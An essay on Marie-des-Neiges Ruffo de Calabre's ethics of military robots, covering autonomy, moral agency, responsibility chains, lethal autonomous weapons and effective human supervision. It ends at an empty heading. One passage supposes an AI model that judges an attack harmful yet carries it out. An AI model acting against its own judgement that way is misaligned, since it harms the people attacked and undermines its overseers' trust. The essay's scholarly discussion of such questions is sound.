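# Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo de Calabre on the ethics of robots and posthumanism

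## Her work, and what she means by a robot's autonomy

Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo de Calabre (born 1987) is a Belgian philosopher who works on the ethics of robots, especially robots in war. Since her doctoral thesis she has asked what happens morally when a machine takes over something humans used to do. The case she has studied most closely is a weapon that selects its own target and fires without human intervention. Such a weapon is called a lethal autonomous weapon system, or SALA in French (*système d'armes létales autonome*), and newspapers call it a killer robot.

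The University of Namur and Paris-Sorbonne jointly awarded her the doctorate on 19 January 2016 for *Problèmes éthiques posés par le remplacement de l'humain par des robots* ("Ethical problems raised by the replacement of the human by robots"). Her supervisors were Jean-Michel Besnier in Paris and Dominique Lambert in Namur. The French defence ministry's library lists the thesis at 381 leaves. In it she surveys military robots, and the software behind their autonomy, as they stood around 2014. She then asks whether a robot can be a moral agent, whether anyone could build an artificial moral agent, and what technical, legal and ethical obstacles such a project would meet in the armed forces. In her abstract she takes the growing autonomy of robots as the sign that they may replace people, so her argument depends largely on what she means by "autonomy".

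In 2017 the thesis won one of the scientific prizes of the IHEDN, the French institute for advanced national defence studies. Catherine Vincent mentions the prize in a *Le Monde* profile, which is quoted in KIKK's festival biography, *Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo de Calabre* (2019). Her chapter on military decision-making, *La robotisation de la guerre et la décision militaire* (2017), appeared in a Brussels collection on artificial intelligence and law. Le Pommier published her book, *Itinéraire d'un robot tueur* ("Itinerary of a killer robot"), in 2018.

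Two shorter texts, both freely available, contain most of her definitions. *The robot, a stranger to ethics* (Ruffo, 2012) is a five-page paper in English for a symposium in Birmingham, which she signed with the short form of her name. *Avons-nous le choix d'utiliser l'IA en temps de guerre* (2020) ("Do we have a choice about using AI in wartime?") is fuller and appeared in a French journal of security and justice. Its author note describes her as a postdoctoral researcher at the Catholic University of Lille and an associate researcher at the research centre of the Saint-Cyr military academy. She was also teaching at the Institut catholique de Paris and at Namur, and sat on the complaints commission of Euro-ISME, the European society for military ethics. This appears to be the latest public list of her posts, and the article appears to be her latest known publication, apart from a collective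 volume on military robots that she listed as forthcoming.

### What counts as a robot

Neither text formally defines "robot". She comes closest in the 2012 paper, where she says that the robots she has in mind have a sensor, a processor and an actuator. The sensor takes measurements, the processor calculates a response, and the actuator (such as a motor, gripper or trigger) carries it out. She counts such a robot as autonomous if it does not need anyone to operate it once it is running. She sets aside a looser usage in which a robot is autonomous simply because it has no power cable.

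Roboticists define robots in general by much the same three parts. George Bekey, who co-wrote a report on military robots that she cites, does so in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010). He adds that a machine can be a robot in some of its functions and not in others. The Predator drone is a robot when it takes off, navigates, lands and keeps itself stable, but not as a weapon, so long as a person decides to fire and releases the missile. Ruffo de Calabre takes a similar view in 2020, writing that a weapon system is a SALA because it fires autonomously, whether or not it flies.

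### From the mine to the machine that learns

Her example of automation in the 2020 article is the mine. It explodes when something sets it off, with no step at which it could distinguish a civilian from an enemy, so people have to make that distinction beforehand by marking off the ground, warning civilians or putting up a barrier.

For Ruffo de Calabre, autonomy begins when a computer comes between the trigger and the reaction. An autonomous device has to process the data from its sensors before it responds, and the response can vary. If no operator takes part in the processing, the device may deserve to be called autonomous, though only for a precise task. The definition does not require the machine to learn or to understand what it is doing. A mine with a microphone and a program that distinguishes the sound of a tank from that of a tractor would be autonomous by her definition. Autonomy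 does not guarantee a better weapon, however. She warns that if the program cannot check whether it is dealing with a combatant, the weapon has the same defect as an ordinary mine.

The distinction between automation and autonomy is less clear in practice than in theory, and her own usage slips just after she draws it, when she discusses "automatic" return fire against a sniper. A machine that shoots back must presumably work out from its sensors where the shot came from, which ought to make it autonomous. The slip doesn't affect her argument there, which is about how the enemy would adapt, but it suggests that automation and autonomy are better understood as two ends of a scale, with many real weapons somewhere along it.

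Autonomy comes in two kinds, depending on who works out the means. Programmers may fix the procedure in advance, as an algorithm that sets what the machine does in response to given readings. Even then, she says, some uncertainty remains in proportion to the algorithm's complexity, so the machine is not always predictable. Alternatively, people may specify only the goal and leave the machine to work out how to reach it. Engineers do this with machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself by working through large numbers of examples or trials. The learned procedure may be a "black box", meaning that nobody can follow how it reaches a decision. There are partial remedies, such as the image-recognition systems she mentions that mark which regions of a picture counted towards the label.

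She illustrates the learning kind with two programs that play the board game Go, both made by Google's DeepMind. AlphaGo learned from games between human players and then played against itself, a stage she leaves out. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned entirely by playing against itself. Both programs aimed to win and found their own moves, so in her terms they have the same kind of autonomy. They differ in where their data came from, and she draws this contrast because armies will have trouble with data.

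She expects that many military tasks will lack the examples that machine learning needs. Developers would then have to use simulated data, with no guarantee that the result would be reliable. She does not explain why a method that worked so well for Go should be doubtful in war, but the difference is that the rules of Go define the whole game, so a simulated game is a real one, while a simulated village under fire leaves out whatever its designers did not think of. If an army collects its data in the field instead, people must do a great deal of analysis to clean them before the machine can handle such data alone, so a weapon that works without an operator may still depend on the earlier work of many analysts.

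### Autonomy as giving oneself a law

Philosophers have usually meant something else by autonomy. The word joins the Greek for "self" and "law", and for Kant a being is autonomous when it gives itself the law on which it acts. In the 2012 paper, Ruffo de Calabre complains that people who believe in moral robots shift from the technical meaning to Kant's. They see a machine that runs by itself, call it autonomous, and then credit it with the freedom that the word implies in moral philosophy. But the robot did not give itself its program. Its autonomy, she writes, amounts to "being able to run a computer without user intervention".

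This is hard to fault as a point about words. A lift runs without an attendant, but nobody concludes that it is free. The machine that finds its own means, which she doesn't introduce until 2020, is only slightly closer to Kant's idea of autonomy, because somebody else still chose its goal.

The slide is tempting because much about moral agency seems to follow from it. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and answer for it. In the opening paper of the same symposium volume, Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby define it as an agent that it is appropriate to hold responsible for its actions and their consequences. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent, while most adults are both. The volume's editors, David Gunkel, Joanna Bryson and Steve Torrance, asked contributors about machines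 in both roles.

Ruffo de Calabre discusses only agency, which she denies to robots. She does remark that a robot has no life, good or bad, "but only a period of use", which bears on whether anyone could wrong a robot. If she is right, there would seem to be nothing in a robot to harm. But she doesn't draw that conclusion herself, and she makes the remark while arguing that a robot cannot pursue happiness, so it would be a stretch to say she has a worked-out position on robots as moral patients.

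### One task for each AI?

In *Avons-nous le choix d'utiliser l'IA en temps de guerre*, Ruffo de Calabre writes that some algorithms can serve as the basis for different applications, but that each AI has a precise task. This is now dated, but it was a fair description of most AI in use in September 2019, the date of her most recent references. AlphaGo, for example, could not play chess. A successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm, but DeepMind trained a separate version for each game, which fits her description.

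The leading AI models of 2026 do not fit it. The same model writes software, proves theorems, summarises a contract and interprets a photograph, and engineers can also use it to control a robot. Its makers did not build it for any one of these jobs. The user sets the task in ordinary language after the model is finished.

Most of her definitions still hold, because few of them depended on the sentence. In a footnote she defines AI as broadly as possible, as a set of programming techniques, and leaves aside whether it resembles human reasoning. A general-purpose model easily fits that definition. The distinction between automation and autonomy also stays the same, because it depends on whether a computer processes sensor data and whether an operator intervenes, not on what else the machine can do. Only the phrase about a precise task needs a new reading. It now refers to the task somebody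 sets on a given occasion rather than the one engineers built the machine for. Bekey's function-by-function approach helps here, because the same model might be autonomous in sorting drone footage and have no part in the decision to fire.

The goal-only kind of autonomy has, if anything, become more important. AI agents, programs that take a goal and work towards it through many steps, fit her description closely. AlphaGo Zero, her Go example, learned how to win before it faced an opponent, whereas an agent may also work out a plan during the task, with intermediate goals that nobody specified. Her wording covers both cases, but the difference is important to anyone who has to approve a weapon, because testers can examine what a machine has learned in training but not a plan it will only make in the field.

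In 2012 she wrote that a robot's decisions are limited to selecting among answers already entered in its program. That description is too narrow even by her own 2020 account, and it does not fit language models, which compose answers that no one entered. Her point about Kant holds without this claim, since a machine may produce novel answers and still not have chosen the law it follows. Her denial that robots exercise judgement relies on it more.

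She also concluded that there are many AIs rather than a single one, partly because she thought each AI has one task. The conclusion holds up better than that premise because she also argues that different makers build in different biases and serve different political ends. She suggests that a system built for China would tend to protect privacy less than one meant for the European market ought to.

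She also says that a system's ethical conformity depends on how people programmed it and on what they ask it to do. With a general-purpose model, what people ask it to do matters more, as her own example already suggested. Software that recognises human shapes can help rescuers find survivors in a disaster zone, which she calls a good thing, but she says the situation is entirely different when the same software is put to lethal use. An inspector who looked only at what the software was built for could therefore miss its use as a weapon.

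## Can a robot be a moral agent or bear responsibility?

In her 2012 paper, Ruffo de Calabre argues that a robot "cannot be a moral agent because it lacks the necessary capabilities". She applies this to robots in general, not only to existing ones. She tests the robot against Aristotle's ethics, then Kant's, and finally a minimal definition of ethics that is supposed to hold whichever theory one prefers.

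### Happiness, judgement and duty

Ruffo de Calabre reads Aristotle as saying that ethics aims at a good life, which brings happiness in the sense of lasting well-being. People reach it through virtue, which requires *phronesis*, the practical wisdom to judge what suits the circumstances. She argues that a robot has neither this aim nor the virtue and practical wisdom needed to achieve it.

Ruffo de Calabre's argument about the aim responds to Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who wants to build ethical military robots. He recommends them partly because engineers can leave out the emotions that cloud a soldier's judgement. She replies that a machine without feelings has no well-being either, so happiness means nothing to it.

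Judging the means requires weighing pros and cons, and some imagination when a case is new. The robot only measures, calculates and picks a response that its programmers put there. Ruffo de Calabre compares it to a hired killer, then decides that the comparison gives it too much credit, because a mercenary chooses his own plan. Virtue also takes empathy, and her example is a crying baby. A robot could check whether the baby was hungry, dirty, tired or in pain, but it is unclear how it would know that the baby was frightened or wanted a lost toy.

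The point about judgement has not held up well, because a current AI model can easily suggest fright or a missing toy when given a description of the scene. The point about happiness holds up better, but it assumes that robots feel nothing, which she takes from Arkin's design and does not argue for. When she considers research into robots that might feel pain or empathy, she answers that such a robot would lose its advertised advantage, since it too could "become mad with grief". This is a good reply to Arkin, but it concedes that a robot might one day have feelings.

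Kant's ethics looks easier to program because it consists of universal rules. In "Prospects for a Kantian Machine" (2006), Thomas Powers proposed starting from the first formulation of the categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on a maxim that we could will as a universal law. Ruffo de Calabre objects that Powers leaves out the second formulation, which tells us to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. She doubts that a robot could do this, quite apart from the problem of expressing it mathematically. Following rules regardless of circumstances can also require terrible acts, such as telling the truth about where a refugee is hiding. For Kant, an action has moral worth only if it is done out of duty, which requires a will.

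She adds that Kant grounds duty in freedom, the immortal soul and God, so a robot with no soul and no last judgement to face has no reason to obey the moral law. This reverses Kant's argument in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where the moral law binds us first and belief in God and immortality follows from it. For Kant, obeying out of fear of judgement has no moral worth. Of the three, only freedom is a condition of duty, so her Kantian test depends on whether a robot can be free, as does her last test.

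### The argument from freedom

Her minimal argument has three premises:

1. An action is moral or immoral only if the agent is responsible for it.
2. An agent is responsible only if it was free to choose.
3. A robot is not free, because even when it "chooses" it follows a selection rule that it did not choose.

It follows that nothing a robot does is moral or immoral. The third premise is the contentious one, and she raises the obvious objection herself. If people are free even though genes, instinct and upbringing shape what they do, why can't robots be free too? She answers that people can partly escape what determines them, while a robot can't escape its program. People have no wings but they build aeroplanes, and the existence of prisons shows that they break laws.

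This doesn't work, because an aeroplane obeys physics like everything else, and a burglar can break the criminal code without violating any law of nature. Many philosophers, known as compatibilists, respond to determinism differently. They hold that people act freely when they act for their own reasons and could respond to better ones, whatever caused them to be that way. Ruffo de Calabre's claim that a robot cannot critically assess the orders it obeys is relevant to this view, but it concerns robots' abilities, which engineers may change.

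She also poses a dilemma. If a robot could disobey its program, it would be a moral agent but an immoral one, and we would scrap it. If it were free and always chose to comply, we could not tell it from an ordinary machine. The second case shows only that we might overlook a free robot. The first conflicts with her view that people have a duty to disobey immoral orders. A robot that refused to shell a hospital would also be disobeying, and it is hard to see why that would be immoral.

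Her argument about the ancient slave is stronger. Some people hope for a robot with a "slave morality", obedient to a moral law that others dictate. She points out that even a slave could rebel and risk punishment, as Spartacus did, and so was still responsible for obeying. The robots she describes have no inner choice about whether to obey.

Ruffo de Calabre says that robots cannot be moral agents in principle, not just with present technology. Her arguments support only the narrower claim that a machine is not a moral agent if it has no feelings, runs a fixed program and cannot question that program. Few people would disagree with this. To exclude every possible robot, she would also need the premise that nothing can ever make its rules its own if its makers gave it those rules. She assumes this premise, but children make it harder to defend, since their parents give them their first rules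 too.

### Arkin's robot that obeys the laws of war

Arkin's proposal does not require a robot to be free or happy. The "ethical governor" in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) is software between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. It contains prohibitions from the laws of war and obligations from the rules of the mission. The robot may fire only if the mission requires the attack and no prohibition applies. The governor then searches for a weapon and a firing position that keep the expected harm to civilians proportionate, and blocks the shot if it finds none.

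The case for such a machine rests on a comparison with human soldiers. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot, and it doesn't take revenge. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq reported mistreating civilians. Robert and Wagner (2021), in *Can we justify the rise in military robots?*, grant that robot soldiers would in theory be free of anger and revenge, but add that accidents would raise serious problems of responsibility.

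Ruffo de Calabre replies that this would be a "legal robot" and not an ethical one. Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney, in the 2008 report for the US Navy that she cites, accept the laws of war as a reasonable approximation to morality. She answers that law never covers the whole of morality. Nor is it complete and consistent enough to turn into a program, or there would be no need for trials. (She suggests that this is an instance of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It is not, because that theorem is about formal systems that contain arithmetic.)

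She is right about the label, but Arkin could give it up, because a robot that committed fewer war crimes than soldiers do would be worth having whatever it was called. Her better reply is that a robot with general rules might regularly do wrong *because* it follows them, in situations where a person would see that the rule no longer made sense. How often that would happen, compared with crimes soldiers commit out of fear and anger, is an empirical question. She offers no figures, and Arkin's survey covers only soldiers.

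Her thesis, *Problèmes éthiques posés par le remplacement de l'humain par des robots*, returns to this comparison. In the abstract she asks what to conclude about moral robots if neither soldiers nor robots are infallible ("aucun n'est infaillible"), and leaves the question open. If both can fail, pointing to failures doesn't decide the question for either side. Lin, Bekey and Abney had already said that the aim was a machine that does better than people, not a perfect one. In 2012 she answered that people are at least responsible for what they do. On that view, a soldier and a robot with the same error rate would still not be equivalent, because only the soldier could be responsible for a crime.

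Soldiers and robots also differ in a way she does not mention. Soldiers make many of their mistakes independently, while every copy of a program has the same fault, so robots with a good average record could still fail catastrophically on a single day. But engineers can correct a known fault in every copy at once, which no army can do with its soldiers.

### Moral agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders would say that Ruffo de Calabre asks too much of a moral agent. In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), they count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm, even if it has no consciousness, intention or free will. They also separate accountability from responsibility. They argue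 that we can hold a harmful program accountable by correcting, isolating or deleting it, without supposing that it deserves blame.

Ruffo de Calabre does not discuss Floridi and Sanders, but she opposes redefining ethics to include robots. She says such definitions begin with loose talk about what robots can do. That criticism hardly applies to Floridi and Sanders, who state their criteria openly. The two sides are closer than they look, because she accepts that a robot can be the "material cause" of a harm, and what Floridi and Sanders call accountability amounts to little more than that. One could reply on her behalf that calling a weapon a moral agent adds nothing to calling it dangerous, and gives its users an excuse. She herself compares blaming a robot to a schoolboy's story that the dog ate his homework.

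An AI model might judge an attack to be harmful when asked about it, yet carry the attack out. For Floridi and Sanders, the capacity to do harm is enough for moral agency. For an Aristotelian, a judgement that doesn't guide conduct isn't practical wisdom. People also do what they believe to be wrong, so the gap between judgement and conduct cannot by itself disqualify the model from moral agency. The model would still be better as an adviser than as an agent, and it could fill the one role that Ruffo de Calabre allows a robot at the end of her paper, which is to suggest answers to people who have an ethical decision to make.

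### Three legal answers

If the robot cannot be responsible, somebody else must be. In *Avons-nous le choix d’utiliser l’IA en temps de guerre*, Ruffo de Calabre says that the responsible person only seems to disappear when no human pulls the trigger, and she reviews three proposals for assigning legal liability.

The first releases the manufacturer from responsibility once it has delivered the weapon. She quotes a 2011 British defence ministry note on remotely piloted aircraft and supposes that states might extend the same logic to autonomous weapons. But the note releases the designers once the aviation authorities have certified the system, which is a stricter condition than delivery because someone must have checked the machine.

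The second proposal makes the person who activates the autonomous mode liable. Arkin's design includes a "responsibility advisor", which records who switched the robot on and has that person accept responsibility beforehand. The proposal makes the culprit easy to find, but the person who turns the machine on may know less about it than anyone else involved.

Under the third, the robot itself would be liable. This requires a legal fiction called electronic personality, comparable to the one that lets a company own property and be sued. Corval (2023), in *Les revendications de droits pour les robots*, describes a version by two French lawyers, Alain and Jérémy Bensoussan, in which each robot would have a registered identity, insurance and its own capital to compensate victims. They reason that if nobody can fully predict a robot, it has a margin of freedom. Ruffo de Calabre had rejected that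 inference in 2012, accepting that complex robots are partly unpredictable but denying that they are free.

Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the European Parliament, took up the idea in a report. In February 2017 the Parliament voted to request work on a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The status never became law. The jurist Nathalie Nevejans, whose criticism Ruffo de Calabre mentions, signed an open letter against it with the roboticist Raja Chatila and others. One worry Corval heard in interviews with specialists was that electronic personality would free manufacturers from responsibility.

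Ruffo de Calabre doesn't choose between the three. She says that all of them, whatever their faults, deal only with legal responsibility. A court can decide who pays without deciding who did wrong, and a contract that releases a manufacturer from liability does not change what its engineers knew when they shipped the weapon.

### The dye and the chain of command

For her, then, moral responsibility remains with people all along the chain of command. The engineer, the politician who ordered the weapons, the officers who ordered their use and the operator who switched on the autonomous mode all bear some of it. She compares this responsibility to a stubborn dye that colours everything it touches, even though it may look diluted to nothing.

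The image of a stain is a good answer to the excuse of having been only a small part of a large system, because a stain doesn't fade when it spreads to somebody else. But it gives us no way to divide the blame. The junior programmer who wrote a map display for a weapon and the general who sent it into a town both touched it, but the programmer is surely less deeply stained.

A remark of hers in *Robotisation du champ de bataille*, a 2026 report from a master's programme at the École de guerre économique (EGE) in Paris, suggests a way to tell them apart. With technology, she says, "on a une responsabilité à la hauteur de ses capacités". The report takes this to mean that as a machine becomes more autonomous, its designers and users must answer for more. The French more naturally means that one's responsibility matches one's *own* capacities. On that reading, those who could foresee the danger,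 refuse to take part or stop the machine answer for more than those who could not. The general would then bear more responsibility than the programmer. She doesn't develop the remark into a rule for sharing blame, and such a rule would leave hard cases, such as an officer who could have learned the weapon's limits but never asked.

Robert Sparrow finds nobody to blame in the same chain. In "Killer Robots" (2007) he imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender. Blaming the programmers is unfair if they disclosed the risk and the machine has since learned things they could not predict. Blaming the commander is also unfair, because the commander's orders did not determine whom the machine attacked. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone we can fairly hold responsible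 for each death, and concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow and Ruffo de Calabre both oppose these weapons, but she sees responsibility all along the chain, while he finds no one who can fairly be held responsible. They differ over what follows from knowingly taking a risk. If an officer sends out a machine knowing there is a serious danger that it will attack surrendering troops, it seems fair to blame the officer when it does, which supports her view. Sparrow's argument is stronger when the weapon has passed every reasonable test, the officer has used it with care and it still commits an atrocity. Everyone may then have contributed to the outcome without doing anything blameworthy. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, in the same 2012 symposium volume as her paper, suggest that a person of high rank could agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. The public would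 then know who had accepted responsibility, though it isn't clear that such an agreement can make someone guilty.

### Remorse and forgiveness

She ends her discussion of responsibility with the dead person's family, who might receive compensation, though she doubts that a demand for justice is only about money. She writes that remorse and an apology often matter more to them psychologically than a conviction. Forgiveness matters too, because just war theory also covers justice after the fighting, and if no people take part in the war, nobody will be there to make peace.

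She gives no evidence about what families want, and others have guessed differently. The American jurist Christina Mulligan, whose argument Corval summarises, thinks that victims could gain from seeing a robot punished, and proposes giving it to them to destroy. That might satisfy their anger, but it would not give them anyone who was sorry. Arkin's design includes a stand-in for guilt, a value that rises when the robot does more harm than expected and eventually disables its weapons. This might do some of what remorse does for future behaviour, but it would be of little use to a bereaved family.

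Her worry seems inconsistent with the image of responsibility as a dye. If the dye stains everyone in the chain, many people could apologise. The two ideas are compatible if the danger is that none of them will own up. A company that the law releases from responsibility on delivery has good reason to keep quiet, as does an officer who can blame an "electronic person".

A person may also owe an apology without being to blame. Bernard Williams observed in "Moral Luck" (1976) that a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel something that a bystander does not, and that we would think less of him if he didn't. An officer who deployed a well-tested weapon with care could be in a similar position. So even if Sparrow is right that it would be unfair to punish this officer, the officer might still sincerely apologize to the family. The philosopher Michael Nagenborg has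 studied whether people could forgive the machine instead, and in an article on Pieuvre.ca he ties forgiveness closely to the way people hold one another responsible. If he is right, and a robot cannot answer for anything, as Ruffo de Calabre argues, then the family has nothing to forgive the robot for.

### Rights for robots

Ruffo de Calabre does not discuss rights for robots in either the 2012 paper or the 2020 article, and she treats electronic personality only as a way to assign liability. Her denial that robots are moral agents does not settle whether they should have rights, since something can deserve moral consideration without being an agent. Some arguments for protecting robots don't depend on what a robot is. Kate Darling, one of the writers Corval discusses, wants limits on the abuse of lifelike robots because cruelty to them might make people crueller to one another. Darling's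 argument is compatible with everything in the 2012 paper.

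## Why a weapon should not select and fire by itself

Ruffo de Calabre does not think military AI is wrong in itself. In *Avons-nous le choix d’utiliser l’IA en temps de guerre* she welcomes it for defence against cyberattacks and accepts it as an aid to the people who choose targets. She draws an "ethical red line" at systems that both select a target and fire without human intervention. She therefore wants a person to certify the target beforehand and a person ready to step in if the system goes wrong while running.

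She presents this as an ethical limit and does not say what law should enforce it. She reports that Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots and PAX have called for a preventive moratorium but does not say whether she supports one.

The line is hard to apply. Ruffo de Calabre names three existing systems that a future legal definition might cover, including Phalanx, a gun that defends ships. *Réguler les robots-tueurs, plutôt que les interdire* (Müller and Simpson, 2015) says that Phalanx can already identify and attack incoming missiles, aircraft and surface craft by criteria that its operator has set. Taken literally, her wording puts Phalanx over the line, at least when its target has a crew. Yet few people would object to a gun that destroys a missile seconds before it hits a ship. The EGE report says that such defences have become normal because they aim at objects and not at people. Ruffo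 de Calabre doesn't say where Phalanx falls, but the word "lethal" suggests that the line could reasonably apply only to weapons that fire at people or at vehicles with people in them.

Her first reason for drawing this line is that there no longer seems to be a responsible human being. Her other reasons concern what such weapons would do to civilians, to enemies and to the state that owns them.

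### Civilians and excessive harm

The rule of discrimination requires armies to tell combatants from civilians and to attack only combatants. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage sought. Ruffo de Calabre says that an autonomous weapon that mistook civilians for combatants and killed them would violate discrimination. If it chose the right target but hit it so hard that many civilians also died, one could ask whether it had violated proportionality.

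She calls these possibilities hypotheses, so she is not claiming that a machine must fail either test. She adds that a weapon that passed both would still raise other ethical questions, which means better sensors alone could not satisfy her.

Proportionality is probably the harder test. EGE argues that nobody can program it in advance, because it depends on the circumstances and on the values of whoever is judging. This argument is less convincing now that AI models can discuss an unfamiliar case in some detail. But whoever has to approve the weapon still has a problem. Although testers can count how often it mistakes a farmer for a soldier, they have no agreed right answers against which to mark its judgements of proportionality.

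Ruffo de Calabre also asks whether an army breaches the principle of discrimination when it trains its AI on civilians' data, since the law protects civilian property in war. This seems to extend the principle too far, because copying someone's phone records may violate their privacy but is not an attack on them.

### How enemies would respond

Suppose an army gives its patrols a device that automatically shoots back at snipers. Ruffo de Calabre expects it to work only for a while. The enemy would switch to mines and grenades, which are safer for the attacker and deadlier for the patrol. This would increase the violence without any progress towards peace.

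This is plausible, but she offers no evidence that it has happened. The argument also isn't specific to autonomous weapons, since a very good human marksman would give the enemy the same reason to switch to mines.

Ruffo de Calabre expects AI for autonomous weapons to spread much faster than nuclear weapons did, because a state needs rare materials and large plants to build a nuclear bomb, while anyone who steals a program can copy it at once. She cites drones as a precedent, since armies developed them first and others later used them for their own ends. Her example is the September 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities, which she attributes to Yemenis. (The Houthis claimed it, but the American and Saudi governments blamed Iran.) She recommends developing only systems that follow the rules we would want others to follow when fighting us.

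The advice is sound but limited, because a state that holds back can avoid supplying a rival with a program but will not stop the rival from writing its own. The weapon can also endanger its owner. Attackers can take it over, or they can deceive its recognition software by altering a few pixels in an image that still looks normal to a person. Ruffo de Calabre regards a human "sentinel" as a defence against both.

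She fears that this spread would tempt states to strike first, because they would face unpredictable opponents with fast-acting weapons. A first strike could then grow into total war, since machines don't tire. She imagines them firing until they have exterminated humanity, but they would need ammunition, fuel and repairs. She has a stronger case that such weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because a small group that didn't need a pilot for each armed drone could launch as many as it could buy.

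### What the state hands over to firms

Ruffo de Calabre thinks the state gives up part of its monopoly on legitimate force if a private company builds the system that decides whom to kill. She asks whether the company's programmers resemble mercenaries but leaves the question open. They mostly don't, because under the definition in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a mercenary must be specially recruited to fight and take a direct part in the hostilities, and writing code in an office hardly qualifies.

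Ruffo de Calabre points out that a firm selling such technology to an army could become a legitimate military target, like an arms factory, and concludes that its employees should at least give their full consent. Her point about consent is good, although under the usual reading of the law the workers remain civilians even when the building is a lawful target.

Her argument works best where the army can't check the product. States have always bought weapons from companies, so the purchase alone can't transfer power. But a company that trains a targeting system, unlike one that sells rifles, partly decides who gets shot, and an army that doesn't understand the system has to accept those decisions. An army would give up much less power if it wrote the requirements, ran its own tests and kept a person in charge of each attack.

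Her example was Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme that led several Google employees to resign. Google withdrew in 2018, but EGE notes that the Pentagon awarded a nine-billion-dollar cloud computing contract to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022. The dependence she worried about has grown, although the 2022 contract is for computing rather than for weapons that fire by themselves.

### What supervision requires

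For Ruffo de Calabre, having a person in the chain of command is not enough if that person simply trusts the machine. She asks for effective human supervision, meaning oversight by someone who understands the machine, can doubt it and can overrule it.

Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA, the American electronic intelligence agency, used a program called SKYNET in Pakistan to look for terrorists by patterns of behaviour inferred from telephone data. The program wrongly labelled an Al Jazeera journalist as a terrorist. The mistake is easy to understand, because a reporter who covers armed groups may well travel and make calls much as a member would. Ruffo de Calabre is most disturbed that the people who reported the case presented it as a success for the machine.

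She says that any program for identifying terrorists faces a mathematical dilemma. A program set to flag only terrorists will miss some of them, and one set to miss none will also flag innocent people. A better program can reduce both errors, but the flagging of innocent people can remain a serious problem even when the program is very accurate.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 people, 100 are genuine targets. The program flags 99% of the targets and only 0.1% of everyone else.

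| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Targets | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone else | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The program flags 99 targets and 1,000 innocent people, so the chance that a flagged person is a target is about 9%. The chance is this low, even though the program classifies 99.9% of the population correctly, because innocent people far outnumber targets. For half of the flagged people to be targets, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about a tenth of its present level.

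Human review helps only if it is accurate. If analysts reviewed every flag and wrongly confirmed one innocent person in ten, about 100 innocent people would remain on the list, along with at most 99 targets.

SKYNET therefore supports Ruffo de Calabre's demand for supervision more than it supports her red line. The program produced names and did not fire at anyone. A pilot who attacked the people on its list would kill the same innocent people as an autonomous drone, without crossing that line. She recognizes this danger when she warns that forgetting to check the machine brings us back to letting it decide alone. But we then learn little from the fact that a human approved the shot until we know what the human checked.

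Her other case is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who was on duty in a bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the early-warning system, Oko, showed five incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflected off clouds had registered as the heat of missile launches. Ruffo de Calabre credits him with preventing a third world war. This slightly overstates his role, since his job was to report an attack and Soviet leaders would decide whether to retaliate, but a wrong report would have left them only minutes to find the mistake.

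She is most interested in why Petrov was able to doubt the alarm. He had studied engineering, while his colleagues, he said, were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. He also found it odd that the Americans would attack with only five missiles. His reasoning resembles the SKYNET calculation. A surprise attack, especially one that small, was so unlikely that an error was the better explanation, even if the system was usually reliable.

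She concludes from this that officers need both ethical training and a detailed understanding of their software. Machine learning makes that understanding harder to get, because a supervisor can't look for the fault in a procedure that nobody can follow. The supervisor can still ask, as Petrov did, whether the result makes sense. Lack of time is harder to overcome, because the crew of a ship under missile attack may have only seconds, whereas Petrov had minutes.

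We also can't tell from one famous success how much doubt is right, since an officer who dismisses a real attack can do great harm too. Ruffo de Calabre offers no way to measure good supervision, though an army could mix known false targets into an exercise and count how many its officers catch.

She applies the lesson to nuclear weapons, writing that the United States seemed to be seriously considering an AI that could decide on a launch. Judging by its title, the article she cites was about a proposal by American experts, not a government plan. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

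### Sixteen rivalries

Ruffo de Calabre says that letting an AI decide when to start a war would be a very bad use of the technology. Her example comes from Graham Allison, an American political scientist who studied sixteen historical cases in which a rising power frightened an established one. She writes that thirteen of them ended in war, and that an algorithm trained on these cases would inevitably decide to start a war too.

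Allison himself counts twelve wars in *Destined for War* (2017). The four peaceful cases include the Cold War and Britain's acceptance of American power in the early twentieth century. The correction lowers the share of wars from 81% to 75%, which makes little difference to her argument.

She is right that sixteen cases are too few to train on. Allison chose them, so they are not a random sample. Even if they were, twelve wars in sixteen cases would give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of just under a half to over nine-tenths.

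A program trained on these cases might predict that war between China and the United States is likely, but somebody would have to give it a goal and a set of options before it could produce a decision. A government that expects war may have all the more reason to negotiate, and Allison wrote about the danger to help leaders avoid it. A programmer could instead train a machine to imitate past leaders, but the list of sixteen outcomes would be the wrong data because it records only how each rivalry ended and leaves out the many occasions on which leaders chose not to fight.

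A prediction could still make war more likely if both governments believed it and each wanted to strike first. But her best argument comes from just war theory and doesn't depend on statistics. The theory allows war only as a last resort and only when a competent authority decides on it, and an algorithm is not such an authority, however good its forecasts are.

### The case for regulation

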